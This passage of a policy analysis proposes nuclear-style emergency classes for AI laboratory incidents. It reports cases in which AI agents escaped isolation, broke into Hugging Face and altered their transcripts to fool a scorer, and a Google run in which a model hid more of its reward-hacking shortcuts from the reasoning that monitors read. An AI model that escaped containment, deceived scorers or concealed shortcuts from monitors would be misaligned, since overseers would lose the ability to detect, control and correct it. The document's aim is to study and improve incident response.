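NEI only advises directors to consider a Potential Loss when they cannot monitor a barrier. A stricter variant of the trial matrix makes the Potential Loss automatic. It needs a definition of "unknown", because Anthropic's staff thought their isolation was intact and so did not regard its state as unknown. In this variant, a layer's state is unknown unless the layer has passed a check since the last change to the model or its environment.

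The variant raises the class at two important times.

| Situation | Layer that staff had not checked | Unchanged rule | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercises before the models attacked | Isolation | Alert | Site Area Emergency |
| OpenAI's tests after July 7 | Isolation after the repairs | Alert | Site Area Emergency |

The second row assumes that OpenAI had not tested the whole repaired environment for other ways out, because the company's account describes blocking known flaws but no such test. A Site Area Emergency on July 7 would have come four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The obvious way to end it would have been to check the isolation before resuming.

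The drawback is a large number of alarms. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among the 141,006, about one in 23,500. If the other runs had also lacked an isolation check, the variant would have put nearly all of them in a Site Area Emergency. Even with one declaration for each group of similar tests, staff could soon start ignoring Site Area Emergencies. Nuclear operators can treat a missing reading as an emergency because readings are rarely missing, but checks may be missing routinely in an AI laboratory that changes its models every few weeks.

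As in the nuclear matrix, unknown layers alone cannot produce a General Emergency, which limits the damage from false alarms.

### A falling indicator at Google

Both versions of the matrix depend on indicators that get worse when a layer gets worse. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which the opposite happened. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, but it trained the model on its own written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because the model may learn to hide what it is doing.

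Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures on reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

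A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a laboratory. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 percent increase fairly measures how many more it took at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Staff who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a drop of about 10 percent, although the total had risen by a quarter and the number of hidden ones had quadrupled. Staff who searched for particular terms would see an even larger drop. The water gauge at Fukushima similarly showed a safer level as the conditions around it got worse.

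The trial matrix would have missed this failure. No alert went unanswered, and no agent falsified a record. The condition based on Mythos 5 would not apply either, because it covers reasoning that persuades a monitor, and here the model left the shortcut out of its reasoning. A further Potential Loss condition could cover this gap by applying when evidence of shortcuts in the model's work rises while mentions of them in its reasoning fall. Staff would then have to compare the two indicators rather than rely on either alone.

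Google's comparison supports the explanation that the training caused the decline, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run without access to the reasoning. Anthropic also found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It traced the error to several configuration mistakes and froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

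### Rules based on harm or type of event

Existing rules for AI incidents are mostly based on what happened or who was hurt, rather than on which safeguards still work. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act as adopted let the European Commission begin enforcing its rules for these models in August 2026.

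| Scheme | What counts | Deadline | Would the findings of June 27 have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Listed incidents, including loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, sorted by the kind of harm | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach |
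| Trial matrix | Status of three safeguard layers | None set; nuclear plants have 15 minutes to declare | Yes, as a Site Area Emergency |

Even the completed attack on Hugging Face fits SB 53's incident categories poorly. There were no reported injuries, so the most likely category is deception. The agents tried to alter their transcripts, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and someone would have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code covers cyberattacks more directly. Its five-day reporting period would have started around July 20, when OpenAI learned that its models were probably involved, though lawyers could dispute how far the code applies to a research model that was never for sale.

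A layer count could start the response earlier because it does not require harm to an outsider. It would also record which safeguards were on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants incident investigations to establish which safeguards were on. Full investigations may take weeks or months.

Rules based on harm can distinguish a few stolen rows of data from a disrupted hospital, while the trial matrix could put both in the same class. They also cover misuse by customers and theft of a model's weights, which the matrix leaves out. A laboratory could use both the rules and the matrix, much as a nuclear plant assesses doses as well as barriers.

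RAND, a US research institute, published advice in 2025 on preparing for the loss of control of an AI system. It covers how governments and developers could detect, escalate and contain such incidents. This is closer to the purpose of emergency classes than a reporting deadline is, but it is not binding.

### Who would have to act

A class is useful only if people know what to do when someone declares it. The responses below are illustrative, though OpenAI and Anthropic took several of these steps after their incidents.

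| Class | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | On-call security staff and the researcher responsible for the run | Check the logs and the status of each layer, and start no further runs of the same kind |
| Site Area Emergency | A director with authority over research and security | Pause the model's runs across the company, revoke its credentials and preserve the records |
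| General Emergency | The director, senior executives and outside authorities | Shut down the model, restrict access to its weights, warn organizations at risk and arrange an independent investigation |

OpenAI took much longer to complete the last of these steps than a nuclear plant would have. It stopped the hacking tests shortly after the July 19 alert, reported by July 23 that it had shut down work involving the model family, and ended all training and use of the research model on July 25. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it began its review and notified the affected organizations four days later.

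A director's authority to stop work across the company has to be clear before an alarm. Researchers may resist it, since many alarms will be harmless and interrupting a training run can be expensive. OpenAI now lets staff who receive the most severe alerts end the experiments involved, and it plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

It is less clear who outside the company should receive a warning. A nuclear plant notifies state and local officials, who already have evacuation plans for the surrounding area. An AI agent on the internet has no equivalent area, and on June 27 nobody could have known for certain whom the agents would attack, though a careful search of the logs could have narrowed down the likely targets. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so OpenAI could have given Hugging Face a specific warning weeks before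 the attack.
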